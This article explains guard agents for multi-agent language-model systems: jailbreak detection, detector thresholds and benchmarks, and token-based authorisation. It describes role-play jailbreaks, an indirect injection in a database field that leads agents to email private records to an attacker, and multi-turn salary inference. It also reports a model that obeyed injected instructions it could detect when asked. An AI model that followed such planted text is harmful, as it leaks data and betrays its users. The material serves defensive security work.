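# Guard agents for jailbreak detection and authorisation checks in multi-agent systems

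## Multi-agent systems and the two jobs of a guard agent

A multi-agent system is software in which several programs, each running on a language model, divide a job, exchange messages and act on the outside world. A guard agent is a separate model-based component that inspects the inputs, messages or actions of those programs and can allow, question or block them. Its two jobs are to recognise text written to turn the system against its owner or users, and to check that each step comes from an identified party with permission to take it. Both matter more in a multi-agent system than in a chatbot, because these programs query databases and send mail, so a successful attack can leak records or move money.

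### Agents, tools and the orchestrator

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, defines an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and AI models. The language model reads the task, makes a plan and picks each step. A memory stores earlier results, and tools, which are functions the agent can call, carry out the steps. Some tools only fetch information (a search, a file read), and others change something (sending an email, running a command). In conventional software, a programmer fixes most of the order of operations in advance, whereas an agent can choose that order while it runs, based on the text it reads. Anyone who can influence that text therefore has some influence over what the agent does next.

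A single model can both plan and act, but larger systems split the work among several agents. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement it describes as popular in industry, in which a central agent, the orchestrator, splits a user's task, hands the parts to specialised agents and combines their results. Only the orchestrator can see the whole system. The downstream agents have no information about each other, which limits the damage that one compromised agent can do alone. However, the whole system depends on the orchestrator.

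Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, illustrate the pattern with an application that retrieves department statistics and emails a summary to a recipient of the user's choice. Suppose the user is an analyst who wants a colleague to have the headcount and average salary of each department. The orchestrator gives the query to a database agent and the delivery to an email agent. The request then travels in hops, a hop being one passage from a user, agent or tool to the next:

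1. The analyst types the request to the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator sends the database agent the part about statistics.
3. The database agent writes a query and submits it to the database.
4. The database returns the matching rows.
5. The database agent sends a summary to the orchestrator.
6. The orchestrator passes the summary and the colleague's address to the email agent.
7. The email agent calls the mail service.
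8. The mail service returns a confirmation.
9. The email agent reports to the orchestrator.
10. The orchestrator tells the analyst that the message has gone out.

The analyst sees only the first and last hops. At hop 7, the mail service deals with a program acting for another program, which acts for a person the service has no direct contact with. The text the service receives came partly from the analyst, partly from two language models, and partly from database rows that any number of people may have filled in over the years.

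### Where a guard can look

Kachuee and colleagues treat a run of a multi-agent system as a sequence of events, each with a type, sender, receiver, content and context. The guard takes each event, along with the history so far and the owner's written policy, and decides whether the event violates the policy and what should happen next. The four possible outcomes are letting the event through, sending the agent feedback so that it can correct its course, pausing for the user's explicit approval, and blocking the event. If several checks disagree about the same event, the strictest verdict applies.

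In the statistics example the events fall at five inspection points.

| Inspection point | Hops | What a guard could catch there |
|---|---|---|
| User input | 1 | An attempt to talk the orchestrator out of its rules |
| Message between agents | 2, 5, 6, 9 | A summary that carries a request the analyst never made |
| Tool call | 3, 7 | A query on a table closed to the analyst, or an unfamiliar recipient |
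| Tool result | 4, 8 | Instructions hidden in a database row |
| Final answer | 10 | A private record in the text shown to the analyst |

The tool call is a guard's last chance to prevent an effect, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The tool result is where outside text first enters the system, before any agent has acted on it. Kachuee and colleagues also list the registration of a new tool as an event. This event matters in systems that add tools while running, because, as Kim and colleagues note, attackers can write instructions into a tool's name or description.

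### Hostile inputs

A jailbreak is an input a user writes to try to make a model do what its rules forbid. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as bypassing the model's built-in safety mechanisms. In the example, the orchestrator might have a rule against releasing individual salaries, and the analyst might invent a role-play in which the orchestrator is a payroll auditor with no such rule. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that spread the user's intention over several harmless-looking turns, which are easier to carry out against agents because agents hold long conversations.

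Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of doing its task. The injection is direct if the instructions are in the user's input. For example, the analyst might paste in a report template from a website without noticing that its last line is an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The analyst would then be the victim of the injection.

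An attack is indirect if its instructions sit in content that the agent retrieves. Naik and colleagues put their instructions in a free-text field for department names, in a table open to ordinary users. Any request for department statistics could lead a database agent to read that field. The attacker doesn't have to communicate with the orchestrator and only needs to get a line of text into a record, for instance by filing a customer complaint that the company's software stores automatically.

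Writers draw the line between jailbreaks and direct injection in different places. Naik and colleagues define direct injection as crafting input to override the system's instructions, which would include many jailbreaks, while Kim and colleagues mean malicious instructions appended to otherwise harmless input. It is useful to distinguish the two by target, since a jailbreak tries to get around a rule while an injection tries to change the task. An injection can therefore succeed by asking for something that no rule forbids, such as having an email agent send an email.

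Xu and colleagues argue that both work because agents join text from every source into a single stream, and the model has no built-in, verifiable way to tell which words carry authority. The developer's rules, the analyst's request and a department name all arrive as text. Xu and colleagues also report that some security analysts conclude that injection may be a permanent structural weakness, and that designers should build systems to withstand it rather than expect to eliminate it.

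### Identity and permission

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request. At hop 2, the database agent receives a message that appears to come from the orchestrator. It can't confirm this from the wording, since Xu and colleagues describe attackers who impersonate a trusted agent or an authorised user by copying their style and habits. The message must therefore include stronger evidence of who sent it. One option in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is a token that a trusted provider signs and the receiving agent verifies.

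Authorisation is deciding whether that party may take this action on this resource now. In the example, the database must decide whether this analyst may read the salary table, and the mail service must decide whether the email agent may write to this address on her behalf. *CAPMAS* (2026), a scheme for passing limited privileges from agent to agent, places the decision at the service, which suspends execution and forwards the token for validation before fulfilling a request. Even if the database has identified with certainty both the calling agent and the analyst it is acting for, the correct decision may be to refuse the request.

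### Two questions that need separate answers

Under these definitions, a guard must decide whether the input in an event is an attempt to subvert the system and whether the party involved is authorised to take the action. A request can pass either test and fail the other.

A harmless request can come from someone without permission. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital administrator who asks for a patient's lab results. The hospital's rules close the lab database to general administration, but a member of staff with access could send the same words and rightly get an answer. The analyst who asks, once and politely, for the individual salaries behind the averages is in the same position. Even a perfect detector (a classifier or prompted model that scores text as hostile or harmless) would find nothing wrong with her message, because the problem is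 her lack of permission to see the data, not her wording.

Hostile text can cause a data leak even when the database's access control works as intended at every step. In the system that Naik and colleagues built, the database agent's access depends on the current user's privileges. If the user lacks them, the agent cannot read the private table or even discover that it exists, so an unprivileged attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking it. The attacker instead plants an instruction in the public table. When a privileged user later asks an innocent question, the database agent reads the instruction and retrieves private records under that user's permission. Its reply then leads the orchestrator to have the email agent send the records to the attacker.

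Four of the five models that Naik and colleagues tested were vulnerable to at least one version of this attack. Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt and extended the test for newer models, and the results varied. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B leaked very little even without a guard, while SpaceXAI's Grok-4.3 had an exposure score of 16.3%, which their guard cut to 0.1%.

The second case can also be seen as a failure of authorisation, because a rule confining the email agent to recipients the user has approved would have stopped the leak. Kachuee and colleagues suggest such a policy for their own example. But somebody has to foresee the need for the rule, and an injection that only falsified the averages in a message to the correct colleague would breach no permission. Permission checks limit what hostile text can achieve, but they do not prevent any harm that the user's existing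 permissions allow.

Software sold or published as a guard may not do both jobs. Kachuee and colleagues state that their framework complements authentication and access control but does not replace them, and that these remain separate engineering work. In practice, other systems often have to check permissions.

### History

The guards of 2023 judged content. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small language model to mark prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, because they wanted something more adaptable than the fixed-policy moderation tools that websites used. Their data set held 13,997 prompts with responses. About half were labelled "safe", and the rest fell into six categories of harm, including violence, illegal weapons and criminal planning. No category concerned who was asking, so a request for a stranger's lab results would fall outside all six.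 Xiang and colleagues (2024) addressed that gap with what they call the first agent built to safeguard other agents. It checks a target agent's proposed actions against written rules, including rules about user roles. *QuadSentinel* (2025) then extended checks to the traffic between agents. It intercepts every interaction in a multi-agent system, allows or denies it, and keeps a running threat score for each agent. By 2026, Kachuee and colleagues had combined checks inside individual agents with system-wide checks on roles, message content and the routes by which agents may reach one another.

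### Scoring a guard

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. If testers plant 200 hostile department names, one per run, and 30 of the runs end with private records in the attacker's mailbox, the rate is 30/200, or 15%. Definitions of success differ. Naik and colleagues count a success only if the right data arrive at the right address, so a run that sends private records to the wrong stranger counts as a failure. Kachuee and colleagues, in their rebuilt version, give partial credit on a scale from no exposure to complete theft. Naik and colleagues also report the inverse of the rate, the expected number of user queries per successful attack, rounded up. A rate of 15% comes to seven queries, which users in a busy office may make in a morning.

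The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the guard blocks. For example, the guard might block the analyst's request for the security department's figures on "injection attempts" because of that phrase. If it wrongly blocks 20 out of 1,000 harmless requests, the rate is 2%. A published figure may refer to a whole request or to a single check, and the difference can be large. A guard that wrongly blocked 2% of harmless events at each of the ten hops, with independent errors, would interrupt about 18% of honest requests.

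Neither number means much alone, since a guard that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Kachuee and colleagues therefore pair attack success with utility, which they define as the share of harmless tasks that the system completes. Utility is broader than the false positive rate, because an agent can also fail a task that the guard did not block. Across six benchmarks and three agent models, their guard reduced attack success from 27.1–30.9% to 4.2–8.8%, and utility stayed above the minimum they had set based on the unguarded system's performance. Several rival defences also reduced attack success but often lowered utility. Kachuee and colleagues tested their own guard, and they have not publicly released its exact prompts for fear of helping attackers, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurements.

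## Detecting jailbreak attempts in user input

A guard that screens user input works at hop 1, before the orchestrator has planned anything. Suppose the analyst sends the payroll-auditor role-play from the previous section. The guard deals with her message in four steps:

1. It gathers the text to judge, which is the new message and, in some designs, the conversation so far.
2. A detector turns that text into a score, often between 0 for harmless and 1 for hostile.
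3. Ordinary code compares the score with one or more thresholds.
4. The guard allows the message, blocks it, or escalates it to a slower check or a person.

*CT0* (2026) describes a language model for security work that screens requests in two stages. The first stage scores each request in about 8 milliseconds. It passes requests that score below 0.3, blocks those above 0.7, and sends the rest to a second stage, which generates a verdict. In one test, about 34% of requests needed the second stage, but that test consisted of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that look like them, which are harder to tell apart than everyday traffic.

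### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set a detector's threshold by first choosing the false positive rate they can tolerate. They then run the detector on a sample of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that only that share of the prompts scores above it. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a tolerated rate of 1%, the threshold falls between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores. The detection rate is the share of attacks that score above this threshold.

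Lowering the detection threshold catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that resemble them, the first stage in *CT0* caught 88.9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.3. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%.

A detection threshold that works on curated prompts can fail on real ones. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied four detectors that look for signs of an attack in the guarded model's internal computations. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on curated instructions, then tested the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the guarded model. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%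 but also exposed gaps in detection. With Llama-2 as the guarded model, the same detector caught 11.4% of one family of attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of that family at 7.6%.

Summary statistics can hide such gaps. With Llama-3, the detector gave an attack a higher score than a harmless prompt in about 96% of comparisons, but with the false positive rate capped at 1%, it caught just 17.4% of attacks. At that cap, none of the four detectors averaged more than 41.6% on any model. The attacks were published jailbreaks from attackers who had not tried to adapt to the detector.

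### Small trained classifiers

A small classifier trained on labelled examples returns a score without writing any text, so it can run on every message. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes an open-source toolkit, used in production at Meta, that includes one such classifier, PromptGuard 2. It scans user prompts and tool outputs for explicit jailbreak techniques, such as an order to ignore previous instructions or formatting that imitates the system's own. Meta's earlier version was also meant to detect subtler attempts to redirect an agent, but this caused too many false alarms because the classifier had no information about the user's goal or the application's purpose, so Meta narrowed the scope.

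Chennabasappa and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2 on a private benchmark, using data sets kept out of its training. At a 1% false positive rate, the larger version (86 million parameters) caught 97.5% of English-language attacks and the smaller version (22 million) caught 88.7%. Checking 512 tokens of text on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, took 92.4 milliseconds with the larger version and 19.3 milliseconds with the smaller one. The original PromptGuard was marginally better than the new 86-million version at ranking attacks above harmless English text, but it caught only 21.2% of attacks at the 1% false positive rate, and a deployed guard has to operate at such strict thresholds.

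PromptGuard 2 has done worse in outside tests. In a comparison on 524 cases in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), the smaller PromptGuard 2 caught 44.4% of attacks. The paper's own classifier, which is much simpler, caught 96.0% in under a millisecond but raised 31 false alarms, compared with PromptGuard's 14. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the larger PromptGuard 2 flagged all three explicit jailbreak phrases but none of 19 bundles of files used in attacks. The test cut each bundle at 512 tokens, so the classifier may never have received some of the hostile lines. Still, one would expect a detector built to recognise jailbreak phrasing to miss attacks that state a harmful purpose in ordinary words.

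Newer classifiers do better on public benchmarks. LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), caught 96.7% of attacks in WildJailbreak, a collection it had not trained on. The collection's evaluation set also contains 210 harmless prompts written to look suspicious. If the test used all of them, the published scores imply about 19 false alarms, a false positive rate of 9%.

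### Prompted language models

A developer can give a general-purpose language model written instructions and ask it to judge each message, instead of training a classifier. The model can take context into account, and the developer can change its behaviour just by editing the instructions. However, each check costs more and takes longer than with a trained classifier.

The evidence is mixed on whether prompted general models or small trained detectors catch more attacks. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), a prompted Gemini 3 Flash Preview caught 91.8% of attacks, while PromptGuard caught 15.7%. But in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests for injections in web pages rather than user input, a 0.8-billion-parameter detector trained for the task was more accurate overall than every prompted model. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95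 to $180.61 for frontier models. A plausible explanation is that small detectors outperform general models only when their training data resemble the attacks they are used to detect.

*BrowseSafe++* also gives a reason to keep the guard separate from the agent that does the work. On 19.7% of pages, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged an injected instruction when asked to look for one but followed the same instruction when carrying out a task.

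*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) combines a prompted model with a library of past attacks. Its input agent first compares a message with stored jailbreak prompts. If it finds no close match, it checks the message against summaries of attack strategies taken from research papers. The researchers ran it alongside three existing detectors, using attacks aimed at the open model ChatGLM3-6B and 1,000 harmless prompts.

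| Detector | Attacks flagged at input | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.5% | 2.2% |
| PromptGuard (2024 version) | 53.5% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.6% | 0.1% |
| GuardrailAgent | 93.1% | 1.6% |

This is among the strongest input-screening results of 2026, but the input check takes 6.8 seconds on average, mostly spent waiting for an outside model. When Chang and colleagues replaced that model, GPT-4.1-mini, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the detection rate fell to 85.6%. Attacks that another language model keeps rewriting were also harder to detect. For one such method, PAIR, detection ranged from 70.0% to 76.9% even with a further check on the output. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, so the 1.6% measured on them may not hold for real users. The same problem occurred with the curated instructions that Tehabsim and colleagues used.

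The library can grow with use. Starting with an empty library, the input agent stored prompts that it had missed but the output check had caught, and its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. However, new examples can come with reduced detection of other attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of one detector's reference examples with samples of an attack family it was missing, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

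LlamaFirewall's second check, AlignmentCheck, is also a prompted model. It reads the user's request, a record of the agent's earlier steps, and the action the agent has just chosen, then decides whether that action serves the request. It does not read tool results directly, because a hostile document could then give instructions to the checker as well. Its instructions are to assume that the action is fine when in doubt.

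On a test set of 300 harmless and 300 hostile scenarios, AlignmentCheck detected over 80% of attacks with a false positive rate below 4% when it ran on a large Llama model. Small models produced far more false positives. Two checks in a sample record took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds, and a check must run after every agent action.

Chennabasappa and colleagues then tried both checks on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks with injections hidden in tool results.

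| Set-up | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The two checks together removed about 90% of successful attacks and about 10% of completed tasks. But these results come from replays of stored runs, all with the same style of injection. An attack counted as stopped if either check flagged it at any point, even after the harmful step.

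AlignmentCheck does little against jailbreaks at hop 1, because it treats the user's message as the legitimate goal. If the analyst persuades the orchestrator to query individual salaries, the query matches her request. Only PromptGuard 2 addresses that attack, and it does so only when her wording resembles a known technique.

### Scripted dialogue rules

The simplest fixed rule searches for forbidden phrases. A set of 75 such patterns in *The Mirror Design Pattern* was right 99.2% of the time when it flagged something, but it caught only 14.1% of attacks. Dialogue rules are more flexible. A developer describes types of message and what should happen after each. In NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, developers write these rules in a language called Colang.

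In *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026) used the toolkit to protect an assistant for SkyWatch, a satellite-imagery platform. One agent handles general conversation, and another writes the calls that fetch images. The guard sits between these agents and the user. It runs each message through input rules and classifiers, finds the matching script, then forwards, redirects or blocks the message. It also checks outgoing replies. Gao and colleagues call this a deterministic policy executor around a probabilistic model. The script is deterministic, but choosing the script for a message can still depend on a classifier's prediction.

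Gao and colleagues compared an unguarded assistant, one with safety instructions in its prompt, and one behind the NeMo guard. A language model played the attacker. It had five turns to corrupt a call to the data service, provoke inappropriate language, or draw the assistant off topic, and it adapted its tactics to the assistant's replies. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.8 or more counted as a success.

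The paper's claim that the guard intercepts all attacks rests on this comparison, in which every score with the guard on was zero. The paper doesn't report how many attacks the guard faced. The standard set-up had four attacker personas for each of the three goals and five repeats, so one full round against one model would be 60 conversations. Even if all 60 attempts were independent and failed, that would still be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 5%.

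A bigger problem is that Gao and colleagues report no test of the guard on harmless requests, and without one a score of zero means little. They found the guarded conversations "overly rigid" and ran the rest of their experiments without the guard, relying on safety instructions in the prompt.

Barua, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians of the Agentic System*, propose a guard agent against jailbreaks that use many prompts in succession, but they offer limited evidence that it works. They give no block rate for the guard and acknowledge that prolonged attacks still exposed weaknesses. Their headline accuracy of 94% comes from a separate experiment, in which a model had to spot rogue systems on a simulated network with prepared replies.

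### False alarms when attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose a company's agents receive 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would catch 95 of the attacks but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms would be real attacks.

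Benchmarks can make alarms look more reliable than they would be where attacks are rare, because most benchmark prompts may be attacks. WildJailbreak's evaluation set has 2,000 hostile prompts and 210 harmless ones. On that mix, 98.4% of the alarms from the two-stage system in *CT0* were real. If only 1 in 10,000 requests were an attack, about 0.06% of alarms would be real at the same detection and false positive rates.

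When attacks are rare, a detector that catches fewer of them may be preferable because it raises fewer false alarms. At the rates Chang and colleagues measured, in about a million prompts containing 100 attacks, GuardrailAgent would catch 93 attacks and raise about 16,000 false alarms, while Llama Guard 4 would catch 68 and raise about 1,000. A company that blocks on every alarm might reasonably prefer Llama Guard, although its 0.1% false positive rate is based on one wrongly flagged prompt in 1,000.

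A second check can remove many of the false alarms if it examines only inputs that the first one flags. In the table below, the second check confirms 95% of the real attacks that reach it.

| Set-up | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check clears 99% of false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Second check clears 90% of false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
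| Looser first check (99% detection, 5% false positives), then second check clears 99% | 94 | 500 | 16% |

The third row may be more realistic than the second. Harmless messages that the first check flags tend to look like attacks, so the second check may well flag them too. The second check also misses a few real attacks, since both checks must now flag a request before the guard blocks it. A first check that flags more messages recovers most of those attacks, but it creates more work for the second check and more false alarms.

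Using two stages also saves money and time. GuardrailAgent costs about $0.006 per input, so checking all one million requests would cost $6,000, while checking only the 10,094 flagged ones would cost about $61. The other 99% of requests would also avoid the 6.8-second delay of a GuardrailAgent check.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports the strongest production figures for this arrangement. The first stage is a probe, a calculation that takes very little compute because it uses activations that Anthropic's Claude model has already produced while answering. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score combined both results. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them and flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a large classifier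 on all traffic. Paid testers found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts.

These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that wants to enforce its own rules on salary data needs to detect different requests and may have far fewer examples to train on. Even a 0.05% refusal rate would mean 500 refusals in the million requests above, and at least 400 of those would be wrong if only 100 requests were hostile.

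### Hard cases

**Intent spread over several turns.** The analyst could learn a colleague's salary without asking for it. She first requests the average salary for a department of five, which is $60,000, and later the average without Dana, which is $55,000. Dana's salary must then be 5 × 60,000 − 4 × 55,000, or $80,000. Neither message would look hostile to a detector that checks each one separately.

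A longer query history improves detection. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector that looks for connections between a user's queries to identify attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. When the minimum history grew from five to ten queries, the detection rate rose from 45.2% to 61.8% and the false positive rate fell from 4.0% to 2.8%. But a guard that needs ten queries to recognise a pattern has already let some of them through. A single-message test can also mislead, because an attack may take several turns to work. In the satellite-imagery tests without the NeMo guard, the first complete success in corrupting a data call came at the fourth turn.

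An attacker can also scatter a request inside one message. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack that hides pieces of a forbidden question across a block of computer code for the model to reassemble before answering. The reply often reveals the hidden request, so it helps to check the prompt and reply together. They found that a classifier that did this left about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as separate checks on input and output.

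A detector can wrongly flag a legitimate question that contains phrases it looks for. For example, a member of the company's security team might ask for three examples of the payroll-auditor jailbreak for a training course. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports a similar problem with documents that an agent retrieves. The original Prompt-Guard-86M wrongly flagged 69% of the harmless documents, because ordinary how-to instructions look like injected commands when the classifier isn't given the user's question.

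More context would clarify the purpose of the training request, but the sender's own explanation proves little. In tests by Gao and colleagues, attackers posing as back-end engineers occasionally got settings into a data call, such as an instruction to override all filters. If the guard relaxed its rules for anyone who mentioned a security job, attackers would falsely claim to have one. Escalating the request makes sense, provided the second check can confirm the sender's role from a source outside the conversation.

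If an analyst who isn't authorised to see individual salaries asks for them politely, the message contains nothing hostile to detect. A payroll manager who is authorised could send the same sentence, and a detector that reads only the text must give both messages the same score. Any threshold will therefore misclassify one of them, and more training on text won't change that. To tell the requests apart, the system needs a verified identity for the sender and a rule about who may read the salary table.

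## Verifying identity tokens at each step

A service usually distinguishes the payroll manager's request from the analyst's by an access token, a short-lived credential that records who issued it, whom it was issued for, which service it is meant for and what it permits. An authorisation server, which signs users in and holds their permissions, issues the token. Each service that receives a request then verifies the token with ordinary code rather than a language model.

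### What a token contains

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which consist of a header, a set of named fields and a signature. The internet standard *RFC 9068* (Bertocci) defines a common layout for these access tokens so that services from different vendors can read them. The table shows a token that the database agent might present at hop 3, when it submits the analyst's query.

| Field | Example | Meaning |
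|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | login.example.com | The authorisation server that signed the token |
| Subject (`sub`) | analyst-417 | The person on whose behalf the request comes |
| Actor (`act`) | database-agent, with orchestrator nested inside | The program now acting for that person, and the one before it |
| Client (`client_id`) | database-agent | The program that obtained the token |
| Audience (`aud`) | statistics-db.example.com | The one service that may accept the token |
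| Scope (`scope`) | statistics:read | The operations the token permits |
| Issue time (`iat`) | 10:00:00 | When the token was created |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:01:00 | When the token stops working |
| Token number (`jti`) | 7f3a91 | A unique label, useful in logs |

Bertocci requires most of these fields. Scope should appear if the client asked for one, and the actor field comes from a separate standard on token exchange. A token can also list the user's roles and groups, so a service could learn that one sender works in payroll and the other does not.

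The signature protects the token's fields from tampering. Bertocci recommends that the authorisation server sign with a private key and services verify with the matching public key, so that a service can check tokens but can't forge them. If the analyst changed her identifier to the payroll manager's, the signature would no longer match. Anyone who holds an unencrypted token can still read its fields.

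When an agent acts without a user, its token may carry the agent's client identifier in the subject field. Bertocci warns against letting programs choose that identifier freely, because a hostile program could register with a privileged user's identifier, and a service that checked only the subject would mistake the program for the user.

### The order of the checks

At hop 3 the database receives the token along with the query. Bertocci lists the checks in this order:

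1. The header must mark the token as an access token. A sign-in token, which has a similar layout but serves a different purpose, fails here.
2. If the token is encrypted, the database decrypts it.
3. The issuer must exactly match the authorisation server that the database expects.
4. The audience must include this database.
5. The signature must be valid under the issuer's published keys. The database refuses any token whose header declares that it has no signature.
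6. The current time must be before the expiry, with a small allowance for clocks that disagree.

The database should not act on any of the fields until all six checks pass, because until step 5 succeeds, anyone could have written them. It then decides whether to allow the query by comparing the query's operation with the scope and any roles in the token. Bertocci leaves the details of this decision to each service.

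Services usually allow for clock differences of no more than a few minutes, but that is long compared with the lifetime of some tokens. If a service allows a two-minute difference, a token meant to last one minute works for three.

### Why every hop checks again

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named the principle behind repeated checks "complete mediation". It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They were also wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions can change in the meantime.

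If only the orchestrator verified the analyst's token at hop 1 in the statistics example, any program that reached the database without going through the orchestrator would face no check. The request also changes from an English sentence about departments at hop 2 to a query that names tables and columns at hop 3, so only the database can compare the token with what the query would read. And if a manager withdrew the analyst's access while the orchestrator was still planning, the check at hop 1 would be out of date.

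Signed tokens only approximate complete mediation. The database can verify one quickly, without contacting the authorisation server, but it then relies on a decision the server made when it issued the token. If the manager withdraws access ten seconds later, the token still works until it expires. The database could instead check every token with the authorisation server, much as services in *CAPMAS* forward a token for validation before fulfilling a request. This closes most of the gap but adds a network call at each hop. Short token lifetimes are a compromise that narrows the gap with less overhead.

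### The statistics request, hop by hop

The orchestrator can't simply hand the analyst's token to the database agent, because the token's audience is the orchestrator. It needs a new token for each agent it calls. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define a standard way to get one, called token exchange. Before hop 2 it works as follows:

1. The orchestrator proves its own identity to the authorisation server.
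2. It submits the analyst's token as the subject token and a token of its own as the actor token. It names the database agent as the audience and asks for the scope `statistics:read`.
3. The authorisation server validates both tokens and applies its policy on who may act for whom.
4. It returns a new signed token, with the analyst as subject and the orchestrator as actor.

The database agent repeats the procedure before hop 3, and the email agent before hop 7. The whole request uses five tokens and four exchanges, and the analyst is the subject of every token.

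| Hop | Sender and receiver | Audience | Scope | Current actor, then earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyst to orchestrator | Orchestrator | statistics:read, mail:send | None |
| 2 | Orchestrator to database agent | Database agent | statistics:read | Orchestrator |
| 3 | Database agent to database | Database | statistics:read | Database agent, orchestrator |
| 6 | Orchestrator to email agent | Email agent | mail:send | Orchestrator |
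| 7 | Email agent to mail service | Mail service | mail:send | Email agent, orchestrator |

The other hops carry replies to these requests and need no tokens of their own. No agent below the orchestrator holds a token that covers both jobs, so an attacker who takes over the database agent can't use its token to send mail.

This narrowing depends on the authorisation server's policy, because Jones and colleagues allow the new token to be narrower than the old one but don't require it. They also note that asking for several services and several scopes in one token grants every combination of the two. Suppose the orchestrator, to save an exchange, asked for `read` and `send` at both the database and the mail service. The token would carry four permissions, including permission to read the analyst's mailbox.

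The standard makes step 1 of the exchange optional, but without it, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others. A token can also include a `may_act` field, which names the party allowed to act for the token's subject. If this field in the analyst's first token names the orchestrator, the authorisation server can refuse an email agent that tries to exchange a copy of that token.

A token exchange can also leave the agent out of the record. If the orchestrator submits the analyst's token without an actor token, the new token identifies only the analyst. The database then cannot detect that a program is running the query, and its log would show that the analyst ran it herself. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. With delegation, the new token identifies both the analyst and the agent.

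The last column of the table is the delegation chain, the record of who acts on whose behalf. It grows by one entry at each exchange, with the earliest actor nested deepest. Jones and colleagues forbid services to base access decisions on earlier actors. The database may base its decision on the analyst and the database agent, but it must treat the orchestrator's entry as information only. A company following this standard therefore can't use the chain to enforce a rule such as "accept the database agent's queries only when the orchestrator delegated the task to that agent".

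The chain also records how authority was delegated, but not where text came from. The token at hop 7 doesn't list the database agent, although the summary in the email came from that agent. If a hostile department name had altered the summary, the mail service couldn't tell from the token.

### Which check stops which misuse

The checks divide the work between them, and most kinds of misuse fail at exactly one.

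| Misuse | Check that stops it | What the service finds |
|---|---|---|
| The email agent sends its mail token to the database | Audience | The token names the mail service |
| An agent presents at 10:20 a token that expired at 10:01 | Expiry | The time has passed, even with an allowance for clocks |
| The database agent tries to delete a table | Scope | The token permits reading only |
| A thief copies the database agent's token from a log and uses it elsewhere | Proof of possession, if the service requires it | The thief can't produce a valid proof |

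The scope check can't distinguish between requests that need the same scope. If the database's owner has put department averages and individual salaries under `statistics:read`, the analyst's request for salaries passes. To stop it, the owner must either split the scope or add a database rule that checks the subject's role.

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which any client that possesses it can use, according to Spring's *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*. A stolen bearer token is genuine, so it passes all six checks until it expires. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), defined in IETF's *RFC 9449*, addresses this by tying the token to the client's key pair. The authorisation server binds the token to the public key when it issues the token, and the client sends a short proof signed with the private key with each request.

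According to *DPoP Validation*, documentation from the sign-in software vendor Authrim, the service checks that the key bound to the token signed the proof, that the proof matches the request's method and address, and that nobody has used the proof before. Because of these checks, a thief who copies both the token and the proof gains little.

DPoP does not protect against an attacker who controls the agent. The agent holds the private key, so it will sign a proof for any request an injected instruction leads it to make.

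### The Model Context Protocol

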